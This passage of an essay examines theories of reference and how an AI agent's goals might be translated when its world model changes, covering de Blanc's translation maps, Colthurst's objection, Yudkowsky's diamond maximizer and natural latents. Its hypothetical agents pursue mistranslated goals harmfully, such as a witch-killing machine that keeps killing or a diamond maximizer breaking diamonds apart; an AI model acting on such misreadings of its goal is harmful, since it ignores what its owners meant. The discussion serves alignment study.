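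Checking whether the core causal description is true gives the right answer for every posit in the table. But, as with the ether, people usually decide what belongs in the core after they know what happened to the posit. For Neptune, the core has to include its pull on Uranus but not its distance from the Sun. Nobody could have used this test on Vulcan in 1860, because astronomers were still trying to find out whether a planet was pulling on Mercury.

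A forecaster could instead ask whether anyone has reliably detected the proposed entity other than through the effect it was meant to explain. In 1860 astronomers could answer yes for Neptune but not for Vulcan. A negative answer is weaker evidence than a positive one, since chemists in 1860 had no direct way to detect atoms either.

People's need for a word best explains what happened to "jade" and "dropsy". Carvers and buyers had the same reasons to group the two jades after Damour's analyses as before, whereas doctors needed separate words for conditions that called for different treatments. This fits Brigandt's view that the purposes for which people use a concept help determine what it refers to. But needing a word can't make the thing it names exist. Astronomers had plenty of use for Vulcan, because they had no generally accepted explanation of Mercury's orbit until 1915, but the planet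 didn't exist.

Whether people need a word, and whether the things it covers are of a common kind, mostly help predict whether they will keep a single word. We can better predict whether the word will still name anything by looking for independent evidence of the thing, or by asking whether it is something that needs explaining. For a goal, whether the word still names anything matters more than whether people keep it. A hospital can replace "dropsy" with several more precise words and go on treating the same patients, but an astronomer who wants to photograph Vulcan will fail under any name because the planet doesn't exist.

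### The choice of examples

The table consists of famous cases, so it can show that the anchoring hypothesis has exceptions, but not how often the hypothesis is right. It leaves out words like "salt" and "oak", and the many posits that scientists soon forgot.

Suppose that 1,000 words in use in 1700 were anchored to samples and 950 of them survive, while another 100 words named posits and 40 of them survive. The survival rates would be 95 per cent and 40 per cent, so the hypothesis would be very useful for predicting a word's fate. But a philosopher who wanted varied examples might choose three survivors and three failures from each group. Half the examples from each group would then be survivors, and how the words were introduced would seem to make no difference.

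## Whether the facts decide between reduction and elimination

The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about whether a word has kept its referent, though the table of thirteen terms treats each case as one that anyone who knew the science could decide. In *Word and Object* (1960) he asked whether physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is a denial that pains exist or a theory of what they are. The answer could matter a great deal to someone whose goal is to lessen pain, because if there are no pains, there is nothing to lessen.

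### Quine's question

Quine called the distinction between reduction and elimination "unreal", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Everyone already accepts that bodily states accompany pain and anger, so he saw no need to add mental states to them. We can then say either that pains do not exist or that they are those bodily states.

Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, explains that Quine was extending an idea from mathematics, and that his model was the ordered pair, in which (a, b) differs from (b, a). Mathematicians can define the pair (a, b) as the set {{a}, {a, b}}. Two such sets are equal only if the pairs have the same first member and the same second member, which is all anyone needs from a pair. Other set definitions would work equally well. Mathematicians will prove the same theorems whether they say that they have found out what pairs are or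 that they have learned to do without them.

Richard Rorty thought that, in the history of science, we call some changes of theory eliminations and others reductions mainly because we react to them differently. On his view, we could in principle even deny that there are tables, though it would be very inconvenient.

Tümkaya argues that Quine and Rorty understood the difference between reduction and elimination but denied that it was important. This is plainly true of Quine, who stated the distinction to dismiss it. William Lycan and George Pappas, by contrast, insisted that philosophers must choose between the two.

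Quine's answer is most convincing when the old states closely match the new ones. If an anaesthetist learned that there are no pains, only certain states of the nervous system, she could aim to prevent those states with the same drug at the same dose. But a priest who learned that there are no demons, only neurological disorders, could not carry on as before, because he would have nothing to drive out.

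### Churchland's case against beliefs

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that beliefs and desires may have no close match either. He starts by claiming that folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining what people do by what they believe, want and fear, is an empirical theory. It has rough laws. For example, someone who fears that something is true wants it to be false. These laws resemble the laws of physics, except that "believes that p" contains a proposition where "has a mass of n" contains a number.

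Neuroscience could smoothly reduce this theory, displace it outright, or do something in between. In a smooth reduction, neuroscientists would identify beliefs with brain states and keep most of the old laws. In a displacement, they would explain behaviour better without using anything that resembles a belief. The temperature of a gas is an example of a nearly smooth reduction, demons are an example of outright displacement, and genes fall somewhere between. Churchland expects the outcome for beliefs to be close to outright displacement.

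Churchland argues only that we should take the elimination of folk psychology seriously, and he gives three reasons. First, folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how infants learn before they have language. Second, it has stagnated. People have stopped using it to explain the wind and the sea, but they explain one another hardly any better than Sophocles did. Third, it does not fit with the sciences from physics to neuroscience, much as alchemy did not fit with the new chemistry.

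The first reason is weak, because a theory that doesn't explain sleep can still be right about why a thirsty man walks to a tap. The third is more serious, but a lack of fit may only mean that scientists have not finished. Geneticists worked for decades without knowing what genes were made of, and nobody needed to eliminate the concept of a gene when Watson and Crick described DNA.

Some philosophers, including Lewis, protect beliefs from elimination by defining them by what they do, whatever they consist of. Churchland replies that alchemists could have protected spirits in the same way. They thought that a metal shines and melts because the spirit of mercury is in it. They could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a disposition to shine, melt when heated and combine with other metals, which many substances do have. Churchland calls this kind of defence a smokescreen and says it would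 work equally well for phlogiston. Schurz, however, argues that "rich in phlogiston" corresponds to a real property of metals, and that this shows what phlogiston theory got right. Churchland and Schurz need not disagree about any fact of chemistry.

### From a false theory to no beliefs

Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, it does not immediately follow that there are no beliefs. People have had very false theories about the stars but were still right that stars exist.

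In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science: The Case Against Belief*, Stephen Stich argued for the further conclusion that there are no beliefs. In *Reply to Egan*, he recalls arguing that people's descriptions of beliefs are vague and sensitive to context, and depend partly on how similar the believer's outlook is to the speaker's. Lycan agreed that folk psychology might be seriously mistaken, but preferred Putnam's causal theory of reference. He thought "belief" probably names a kind of inner state that carries information, and that this state may have only a few of the properties people expect of beliefs. If so, psychologists could correct most of what we think about beliefs without showing that there are none.

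The eliminativist's argument therefore needs a descriptive theory of reference, and a causal theory blocks it. Stich might have responded by defending the descriptive theory, but he came to doubt that either side could settle the matter in this way. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, set out the eliminativist's argument roughly as follows:

1. "Belief" is a term of an empirical theory, folk psychology.
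2. That theory is radically false.
3. A theoretical term refers to whatever has most of the properties that the theory describes, so the terms of a radically false theory refer to nothing.
4. So "belief" refers to nothing.
5. Something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it.
6. So there are no beliefs.

Lycan replaces the third step with a causal theory, concludes that "belief" does refer to something, and uses the fifth step to conclude that there are beliefs.

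Bishop and Stich accept the fifth step, which looks trivial, but they object that it has to be true of the same relation that the third step describes. Philosophers have proposed many relations between words and things, and these do not all connect "belief" with the same things. At most one of them can make the fifth step true, so anyone who uses the argument must show that the third step describes that one. Bishop and Stich say that, as far as they know, nobody has tried. Deflationists, who think that principles like the fifth step are all there is to say about reference, don't have this problem, but they would have to find out whether there are beliefs before they could say whether "belief" refers.

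Philosophers have arguably done more to justify their theories than this suggests. They revised the simple causal theory because it made "phlogiston" refer to oxygen. By a principle like the fifth step, that would mean oxygen is phlogiston, which hardly anyone accepts. In effect, they tested a theory of reference against what they already thought existed. A theory that passes many such tests deserves some trust in a new case. However, two theories can give the same results for phlogiston and water but different results for belief.

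An eliminativist might also avoid the word "refers" and argue that nothing in the brain has the features a belief must have. But then she faces Lewis's problem about "near enough" again, because she has to say which features those are and how many of them a state can lack and still be a belief.

### Experiments on names

Philosophers usually test theories of reference against their own judgements about examples. One of Kripke's best-known examples is about Kurt Gödel, who proved an important theorem in logic. Many people know nothing else about him. Suppose that an unknown man called Schmidt had really proved the theorem, and that Gödel had stolen the manuscript. On a simple descriptive theory, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they said "Gödel", because he would fit their description, "the man who proved the theorem". Kripke thought it clear that they would be talking about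 Gödel.

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong. Each student read four stories in English, two modelled on the Gödel example and two on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah. Students scored one point for each answer that agreed with the causal theory. On the Gödel stories, the Western students averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese students 0.63. In a smaller pilot study, the averages were 1.42 and 0.65.

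Students from the same culture disagreed too. *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) reports that up to 45 per cent of Americans gave the descriptive answer to a story, and over 30 per cent of the Chinese students sometimes gave the causal one.

The Jonah stories are closer to the question of elimination, because they concern whether a name refers to anyone at all. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, point out that if the biblical story is false, the description theory implies that Jonah did not exist. Kripke thought the false stories could still be about a real Jonah. Machery and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on these stories, with averages of 1.23 and 1.32. Most answers in both groups agreed with Kripke, but more than a third did not. Machery and colleagues warn that these stories were long and complicated,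 and that people may be reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about nobody.

Critics of the study noticed that readers might answer the question about Gödel from the point of view of either the narrator, who knows about the theft, or the speaker, who does not. When experimenters removed this ambiguity, Western participants tended to agree with Kripke, but most East Asian participants still gave the descriptive answer. Some philosophers also think that the question doesn't distinguish the person a speaker has in mind from the person the name refers to. In translated versions, phrases like "the man who proved the theorem" may become ambiguous, because Chinese and Japanese have no equivalent of "the".

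Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson argue in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma* that these experiments do little to decide between the two theories, and that the Gödel example has a smaller role than Mallon and colleagues suppose. Kripke had other arguments, including that people who know almost nothing about Einstein can still talk about him. Someone who disagrees with Kripke about Gödel can accept this. The experiments therefore do more to undermine confidence in the Gödel example than to support the descriptive theory.

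### Catoblepas and wildebeest

Goals contain words for kinds of things more often than people's names. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* reviews experiments on such words. In one set, based on Twin Earth, Braisby, Franks and Hampton asked about "cat" and other common words. Only 58 per cent of responses in one experiment and 76 per cent in another agreed with the causal theory. Many participants also contradicted themselves by giving the same verdict on the statement that Tibby was a cat, though not a mammal, and the statement that she was not a cat but a robot controlled from Mars.

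Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that a word for a natural kind can have a descriptive reading in one conversation and a causal one in another. One of their examples is the catoblepas, which people in the Middle Ages described as an animal like a bull, with a head too heavy to lift. No such animal has ever existed, but suppose the description came from people who had seen wildebeest and misunderstood what they saw. Then catoblepas are wildebeest on the causal reading and don't exist on the descriptive one. Nichols and colleagues found that context influenced which reading participants used, and some participants seemed to contradict themselves.

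One explanation is that "Catoblepas eat grass" seems to presuppose that there are catoblepas, so a charitable listener may look for some real animal that the speaker could mean. "Catoblepas exist" asserts that there are catoblepas rather than presupposing it. A person might therefore deny that catoblepas exist and, a minute later, agree that they eat grass.

*Fake gnus!* (2021) disputes that the words are ambiguous. It argues that the experiments don't support this view and that the usual arguments against descriptive theories also apply to it. When Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", only 17 per cent did so. In Tobia, Newman and Knobe's study, about half chose a similar answer about the water-like liquid, so the wording or the example may make a large difference.

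In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Michael Devitt and Brian Porter tried a different method. They told participants a fuller version of the catoblepas story and had them write their own sentences, to avoid suggesting wording to them. They hoped the results would support the causal theory, but found both descriptive and causal elements, and more contradictions. They concluded that some kind terms may be descriptive, some causal, and others ambiguous or a mixture. They also suspect that strange stories and unfamiliar words make poor tests, because participants are not competent with the words. The warning is sensible, but people whose goals contain a term that science has just overturned would also be in an unfamiliar situation.

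### Whether a theory of reference can settle the matter

Mallon and colleagues argue that if judgements about reference vary this much, philosophers should stop using theories of reference to decide what exists. They consider several ways to keep such a theory, including choosing it for its consequences, for instance because it supports a belief in scientific progress. But a philosopher who chooses a theory for that reason can't also use it as independent evidence for those consequences.

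Alternatively, she might say that each person's words refer in the way their own judgements imply. One speaker could then truly say that there are no beliefs, and another could truly say that there are. They would not contradict each other, just as someone in New York who says it is noon does not contradict someone in Paris who says it isn't. But people who share a language and a culture can differ in these judgements, and nobody has examined their own judgements about enough examples to know whose they share. We would therefore never know whether two people who seemed to disagree really did. Mallon and colleagues think this is absurd enough to rule the proposal out.

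A better reply uses Carnap's idea that we can replace a vague notion with a more precise one if the new notion serves our purposes better. Philosophers could choose a precise notion of reference in this way and use it to argue about beliefs. This would justify their choice even if people's judgements about Gödel differed. But people with different purposes could then reasonably choose different notions and reach different conclusions about what exists.

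### One instruction and two aims

Suppose a school tells two machines to give its pupils as many true beliefs as possible. Years later, both machines learn the same completed neuroscience, which shows that Churchland was right. The brain contains states that carry information and guide behaviour, but these have few of the properties that people attribute to beliefs.

The first machine uses a descriptive theory of reference. It concludes that no pupil has ever had a belief, so no lesson can bring it closer to its goal, and it stops paying the teachers. The second uses a causal theory, concludes that "belief" names the states that neuroscientists have found, and goes on paying them. The machines agree about every brain and every examination result, so more neuroscience would not settle their disagreement. Saying that each is right by its own theory of reference, as the two people on the telephone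 can both be right about the time, would not help much either, because only one machine can decide how to spend the money.

If the states the second machine has found are not much like sentences, it may also be unclear what it would mean for one of them to be true. The machine would then have kept a referent for "belief" but lost the property it was supposed to promote, as the telescope makers did when they identified the ether with a field that cannot be at rest.

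### How many cases are open

The two machines would agree about most words. "There is water in the reservoir" is true on either theory, because the liquid fits people's description of water and is also the kind they have always used the word for. The machines would also agree about "light", which physicists clearly kept, and "demon", which physicians clearly dropped. A defender of the distinction between reduction and elimination can therefore admit that its border is vague. People can disagree about whether a man with thinning hair is bald without doubting that some men are bald and others are not.

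This seems right, and it answers Rorty well. Electromagnetic radiation does most of what people thought light did, while nothing does most of what they thought demons did, so we don't treat the two differently just because we react to them differently. Any reasonable standard for "near enough" would count light as reduced and demons as eliminated, so for practical purposes the facts decide these cases.

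It offers less comfort to someone with a goal, because a goal may depend on a single word. If that word is near the border, the problem is serious even if only one word in a hundred is. "Belief" may be such a word, though nobody can be sure until they know how the neuroscience turns out. "Pain", the word Quine asked about, seems safer. People learn it partly from their own burns and bruises, so a causal theorist has samples to point to, and most people consider it essential to pain that it hurts. A new theory of the brain could change almost everything else they believe about pain without giving someone with a burnt hand any reason to doubt that it hurts.

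## Translating a goal from an old world model to a new one

The school's two machines gave different answers about whether "belief" still referred to anything, and no further fact about the brain could settle the question. An engineer might avoid it by giving a machine a rule for translating its goal from one world model to the next, whether or not the old words still refer to anything. De Blanc proposed such a rule in 2011.

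### Scoring new states by old ones

De Blanc considers agents whose models are small enough to write out as tables. A model lists the possible hidden states of the world. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensory reading in each state. The agent starts with an old model, O₀, and a utility function U over its states. It then adopts a new model, O₁, with different states, though its sensors and possible actions stay the same.

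The idea is to leave U alone and translate the states. A translation map, φ, takes each new state and gives a probability distribution over the old ones. The agent scores a new state s by averaging the scores of the old states o that it might correspond to:

U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o).

Mathematicians write this new utility function as U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then U. The map φ takes new states to old ones because the agent needs scores for the states it now believes in.

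The agent still has to find φ. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on how the two models behave, so the names of the states play no part. He looks for maps that let each model simulate the other. Suppose the agent wants to know what an action will do in some new state. It could translate the state into the old model, work out there what the action does, and translate the result back with a second map, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. If the maps are good, this prediction will be close to the new model's own. The same should hold in the other direction, and translating a state should not change what the agent expects to sense. The best maps make this total as small as possible:

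Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all states. The divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen. The second and fourth terms follow de Blanc's verbal description rather than his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ there. This must be a slip, because matrices of those sizes cannot generally be multiplied.

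### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places score 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. After ten runs of a simple search program, the best map was this:

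| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two ends in the new model correspond to the same ends in the old one, and the new middle place is about equally likely to correspond to either of the old inner places. The five places therefore score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer.

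The translation loses some information. If the agent translates the middle place into the old model and back again, it recovers the middle place with a probability of only 0.276. Place 2 (0.360) and place 4 (0.355) are each more likely. The loss also makes the agent's predictions less accurate. An agent that steps left from the middle will arrive at place 2. If it predicts the step using the old model, it starts from old place 2 or 3 and ends at old place 1 or 2. Translating back gives place 1 a probability of about 0.51 and place 2, the correct answer, a probability of only 0.35.

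This makes no difference to an agent that wants to stand at the end, but it could matter for other goals. Suppose the owner had wanted the agent at the third of the four old places because there was a door there. The map gives new place 4, next to the right end, a score of 1 and the middle place about a half, so the agent would go to place 4. If the door is at the middle place, third from the left, the agent would have gone one place too far.

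De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it needs too much computation for large models. His program also settled on several different maps, and he reports the best one. An agent that stopped searching too early might adopt a worse map and pursue a different goal.

### A staircase where the owner wanted a slope

Colthurst (2013) objects that U∘φ may not be what the agent really wants. He imagines a robot that wants to get as far as it can along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9. The robot then discovers that the line has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ maps new positions 0–9 to old position 0, 10–19 to old position 1, and so on, all the positions in each block of ten get the same score. Positions 90–99 all score 9, so a robot that reaches 90 has no reason to continue.

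Colthurst would prefer a smooth slope, in which position x scores x/10. To get one, he would have the designer rate all possible utility functions in advance, favouring, for instance, smooth, symmetrical or simple ones. The robot would then choose the highest-rated function that agrees with the old scores on average. (His slope averages 0.45 over the first ten positions instead of 0, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere would fix this without changing any choice.) He calls the ratings "meta-preferences" and admits that the designer cannot derive them from mathematics alone. For example, if a robot is cautious about gambling with one resource and then discovers another, its old utility function doesn't determine whether it should be cautious with the new one.

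A reader replied to Colthurst that de Blanc's φ gives probabilities, so the new scores need not jump. The corridor example supports this. If its agent had wanted to be as far right as possible, with old scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the published map would give the five new places scores of 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. The steps are uneven, but no two places tie. The staircase therefore comes from the map Colthurst chose, and de Blanc's search might find a better one. Colthurst is still right that the old goal did not rank positions the robot could not yet tell apart, and averaging is only one way to rank them.

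He also thinks that an agent seldom needs to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually suggests how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. Reductions often provide this kind of link, since physicists who explain temperature by energy have to say how the two are related. Eliminations provide it less often. Lavoisier wanted chemists to give up phlogiston and had little reason to tell them what to put in its place.

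### Keeping the iron rich in phlogiston

De Blanc does not discuss phlogiston, but his method is easy to apply to a simplified version of the warehouse full of iron. In the machine's old model, a piece of iron is either rich or poor in phlogiston. In its new model, the iron is either unoxidised or oxidised. The machine can heat the iron in air or heat it with charcoal, and it can see whether it has metal or calx. Both models predict that heating in air will leave calx and heating with charcoal will leave metal, whichever the machine started with. If we list the metallic state first and separate the rows with a semicolon, the matrices are the same in both models:

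T(air) = [0 0; 1 1], T(charcoal) = [1 1; 0 0], A = [1 0; 0 1].

The best map is then

φ = [1 0; 0 1],

which sends "unoxidised" to "rich in phlogiston" and "oxidised" to "poor in phlogiston". With this map and its inverse, every term in de Blanc's total is zero. The opposite map would make the machine expect calx when it sees metal, so the total would be infinite. The owner wanted iron rich in phlogiston, so U gives that state 1 and the other 0. U∘φ therefore gives 1 to unoxidised iron and 0 to oxidised iron, and the machine mends the roof.

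Philosophers usually say that "phlogiston" names nothing, but the goal survives because, as Schurz argued, the two theories describe the same pattern of changes. The machine doesn't have to determine whether phlogiston exists. It also avoids the mistake of identifying phlogiston with oxygen, which would reverse the pattern and lead the machine to let the iron rust.

The method also has a weakness, because its search returns a map even when the two models fit badly. Lewis held that a term names the nearest thing to what a theory describes, provided it is near enough. De Blanc gives a way to measure nearness but doesn't require the match to be near enough. A designer could add that requirement by telling the machine to stop and ask for help if the total stays above some limit. But someone would have to choose the limit, and that choice might determine whether the machine translates a goal about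 demons or stops to ask for help.

### Diamonds in a world without basic atoms

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Even this goal is hard to define in terms of a world model that might change.

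In some models, a programmer would not know where to look for diamonds. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every program that might predict what it will sense. The article *ontology identification* points out that there is no general way to count the diamonds an arbitrary program represents. It therefore describes a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all simulated universes with classical atoms as their basic parts. This agent's utility function can count the carbon atoms that have four carbon neighbours.

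When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. It has to explain the results using classical atoms. One hypothesis is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. The agent prefers simple hypotheses, and this one is much simpler than an enormous list of exceptions, one for each strange result. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. It is hard to guess what that would lead it to do in our universe.

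Letting the agent believe in quantum physics would not help if its utility function stayed the same. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure that the universe is quantum, but its function gives every outcome in such a universe a score of zero because carbon atoms are not basic objects there. Its choices then depend entirely on the one-in-a-million chance that the universe is not quantum. Similarly, a machine with a goal about phlogiston would have no reason to prefer any action if it were certain that phlogiston did not exist, but if it were only nearly certain, it might act as if the old theory were true.

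Common sense suggests that the agent should redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. It would then have to decide which isotopes count. Most carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and *ontology identification* asks whether carbon-14, with eight, should count. Carbon-13 is a more practical problem. According to CIAAW's *Carbon*, from the international commission on atomic weights, it makes up about 1 per cent of natural carbon, while carbon-14 is too rare to have a significant effect on carbon's atomic weight. If only carbon-12 counts, an atom in a diamond qualifies only if it and its four neighbours are all carbon-12. The chance of that is about 0.99⁵, or 95 per cent, so about one atom in twenty would fail. A machine built to maximise diamond would then have a reason to break up existing diamonds and sort the isotopes. As with heavy water, the original goal does not settle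 whether carbon-13's extra neutron matters.

The same article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who values people may learn that minds depend on various parts of the brain, some of which chimpanzees also have. Redefining "person" in terms of these parts would mean deciding whether to care about chimpanzees, and facts about brains are not enough to settle that.

*Ontology identification* says that nobody has a candidate formula for translating goals in such cases, but this overlooks de Blanc's, which is at least a candidate for small models. His method would not help the agent that can consider only classical atoms, though, because that agent never adopts a new model.

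The agent could instead ask its programmers what they meant, but if it has defined a programmer as something made of basic carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests giving the agent specifications, such as written descriptions, images and recordings, which it matches to structures in whatever model it learns, so the designer doesn't need to know the model in advance. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

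Hibbard's specifications have the same weaknesses as the theories of reference. A written description may fit nothing in the new model, and a picture works like a sample, so it raises the qua problem. The cause of a picture of a diamond could be the diamond, the light it reflected, or the underground pressure that formed the diamond. The agent would have to know which of these causes the designer meant.

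### Valuing what a thing is made of

Yudkowsky recommends a simpler rule in the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*. If X turns out to be made of Y, then by default we should value Y as we valued X. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, and want the world to be warm even where nobody can feel it. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks these people should say that the water in the kettle is as hot as ever, and that they have learned what its heat consists of. Some might instead despair and say that there is no such thing as heat, only moving particles. They may feel nothing when they picture the particles, because their feelings attach to the familiar idea of warmth, so he suggests that they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine the motion.

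He admits that the facts do not force anyone to follow this rule. A person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who came to care about the motion, and neither would want to change. The rule is advice for people who have not yet decided. Quine also thought that we could describe such discoveries as either reduction or elimination. Arbital adds a practical reason to choose reduction, since it makes little sense to adopt a view on which nothing has value.

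Some cases need more than the default. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers along with the heat of fires, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both. Someone taught that the valuable thing about heat was caloric could look for whatever in modern physics is most like a weightless fluid, perhaps electricity, or go back to the liking for warmth he had before he heard of caloric. Arbital favours going back when a belief about what is valuable rests on a mistake about the facts. The family that hired the exorcist could also go back in this way.

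De Blanc's method would treat caloric differently. It compares how states behave, so it would match "full of caloric" with "hot" and not with electricity, however much electricity resembles a fluid. A machine with this goal would not need to go back to anything.

Yudkowsky's rule applies only once we know that X is made of Y, so it cannot help the school's two machines, which disagree about whether beliefs are made of anything in the brain. The rule also passes on any mistake about what Y is, such as the textbook claim that temperature is simply the average kinetic energy of molecules.

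### Three degrees of difficulty

Pärnpuu argues that translating goals is several separate problems, and sorts changes in a model's level of detail by how hard they are to handle. The easiest changes have a bridge law, as in the molecular theory of heat, because the agent can use the law to replace the old term with the new one.

Multiple realisation makes a goal harder to translate. Two people who burn their hands may both be in pain although their brain activity differs, and different combinations of genes can give people blue eyes. An agent that knew of only one such combination would not realise that it had a problem. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could look for what the cases have in common, such as how people react to a burn, but warns that behaviour can mislead it about mental states.

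The hardest cases involve incommensurability. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that a new general theory can replace an old one's concepts so completely that the two sets have no logical relation, even if both theories explain the same observations. One example is the change from Newton's concept of mass to Einstein's. Pärnpuu thinks an agent could not translate a goal across such a change by logic or by gathering more data, and would need some understanding of both theories.

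This order makes sense for an agent looking for a new equivalent of each old term. But multiple realisation is less of an obstacle to de Blanc's approach, because φ maps new states to old ones. Any number of brain states can map to "in pain", so the agent does not need to find one physical state common to all cases of pain. It still has to find out which brain states should map to "in pain".

"Mass" remains difficult because one new state can fit two old descriptions. Suppose an agent is told to keep the mass of a space probe at 1 kilogram. The probe's proper mass is 1 kilogram, but it is travelling so fast that its relativistic mass is noticeably higher. If φ gives each reading a probability of one half, the agent will consider its goal half achieved, and could achieve the rest by stopping the probe. The agent knows everything about the probe, so these probabilities reflect only uncertainty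 about what its instructions mean. In the corridor example, they reflected a loss of detail about where the agent was.

Pärnpuu adds a category of "warrantless" goals, which depend on a mistake about what causes what. Suppose someone in the Middle Ages had built a machine to get rid of disease by killing witches. The machine would eventually detect that killing them made no difference. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see what would justify replacing "witches cause diseases" with "bacteria and viruses cause diseases", since the two claims have so little in common.

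De Blanc's method could supply a connection, but not necessarily a good one. If the machine's old model mainly predicted that people would fall ill when a witch was nearby, the search might match witches with infections, and the machine would start cleaning the wells. If the model mainly predicted that neighbours would accuse certain women, the search might match witches with unpopular women, and the killing would continue. The designer's choice of what the machine can sense could therefore determine which happens.

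### When a translation is guaranteed

Since a search may find a bad map, it would help to know in advance which concepts will translate well. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about this for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that the value of her variable can be worked out from the value of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

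One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, such as the air in a room. Temperature meets two conditions for any two well-separated portions of that air. First, once Alice knows the temperature, she can learn nothing more about the details of one portion from the details of the other. Second, she could work out the temperature from either portion alone. If Bob's variable also explains everything the two portions have in common, it must contain the temperature, because that is one of the things they have in common.

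Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other kind of variable has this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either portion as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable must be something she could work out from either portion alone. The position of a single molecule in the first portion fails this test, because the second portion contains no information about it. Schurz's proof about phlogiston likewise needed more than one kind of experiment.

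The theorem allows for small errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations in question. They may disagree about other observations, so the theorem can be useful even though scientists usually adopt a new theory because its predictions differ from those of the old one. For example, classical and quantum physics give almost the same predictions for the air in a room, so an agent told to keep the room at 20 °C should be able to translate its goal. Their predictions for a crystal near absolute zero are very different, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent could translate a goal about the crystal.

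## Goals given in ordinary words to systems that learn language

De Blanc's agents have an explicit utility function over states that can be listed. With the AI systems most people use today, a user instead types a sentence, such as "find the town's elms and have them treated for beetles", and a language model that learned the word "elm" from a vast amount of human text tries to carry it out. No programmer has assigned a number to each possible state of the town's trees, so if botanists change their minds about elms, the system has no table to translate. The right action depends on what "elm" refers to in the user's sentence, but the system's actual behavior will depend on its training.

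### Elms and beeches

Putnam admitted in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech. He knew only that each was a common deciduous tree. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, and if he had pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong.

Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only the testers need a method of recognising the metal, and the rest can rely on them. He guessed that every linguistic community has some words of this kind and that science adds more, as chemistry did with "water" when it produced the first experts on what counts as water.

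Philosophers often describe this as deference to experts. In *Reference Without Deference*, Cappelen and Deutsch point out that Putnam's paper never uses the word "deference", and argue that people can share a word's reference without it. Someone who trusts a guru instead of doctors can still talk about arthritis. It is also hard to say who the relevant experts are, since a leading arthritis specialist may speak only Mandarin and never have heard the English word. Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish between believing what experts say about a thing and wanting one's word to refer to whatever the experts use it for.

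A system that believes botanists about which trees are elms can correct its mistakes, but if it also lets them decide what "elm" means in its instruction, a decision about naming can change its goal. If botanists moved one species out of the elm family, the system might stop treating those trees even though beetles would still attack them. A user may sometimes want this, but chemists would have let heavy water into the town's reservoir, so experts on a subject are not always the right people to decide what an instruction about it covers.

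### Whether a model's words refer

Putnam had seen trees, but a model trained only on text has not. Sceptics argue that such a model receives only the forms of words, which do not determine what the words name. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply with the example of a student called Luke. He has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which credits him with proving arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, even though the only real information he has fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name in it would not refer to anyone.

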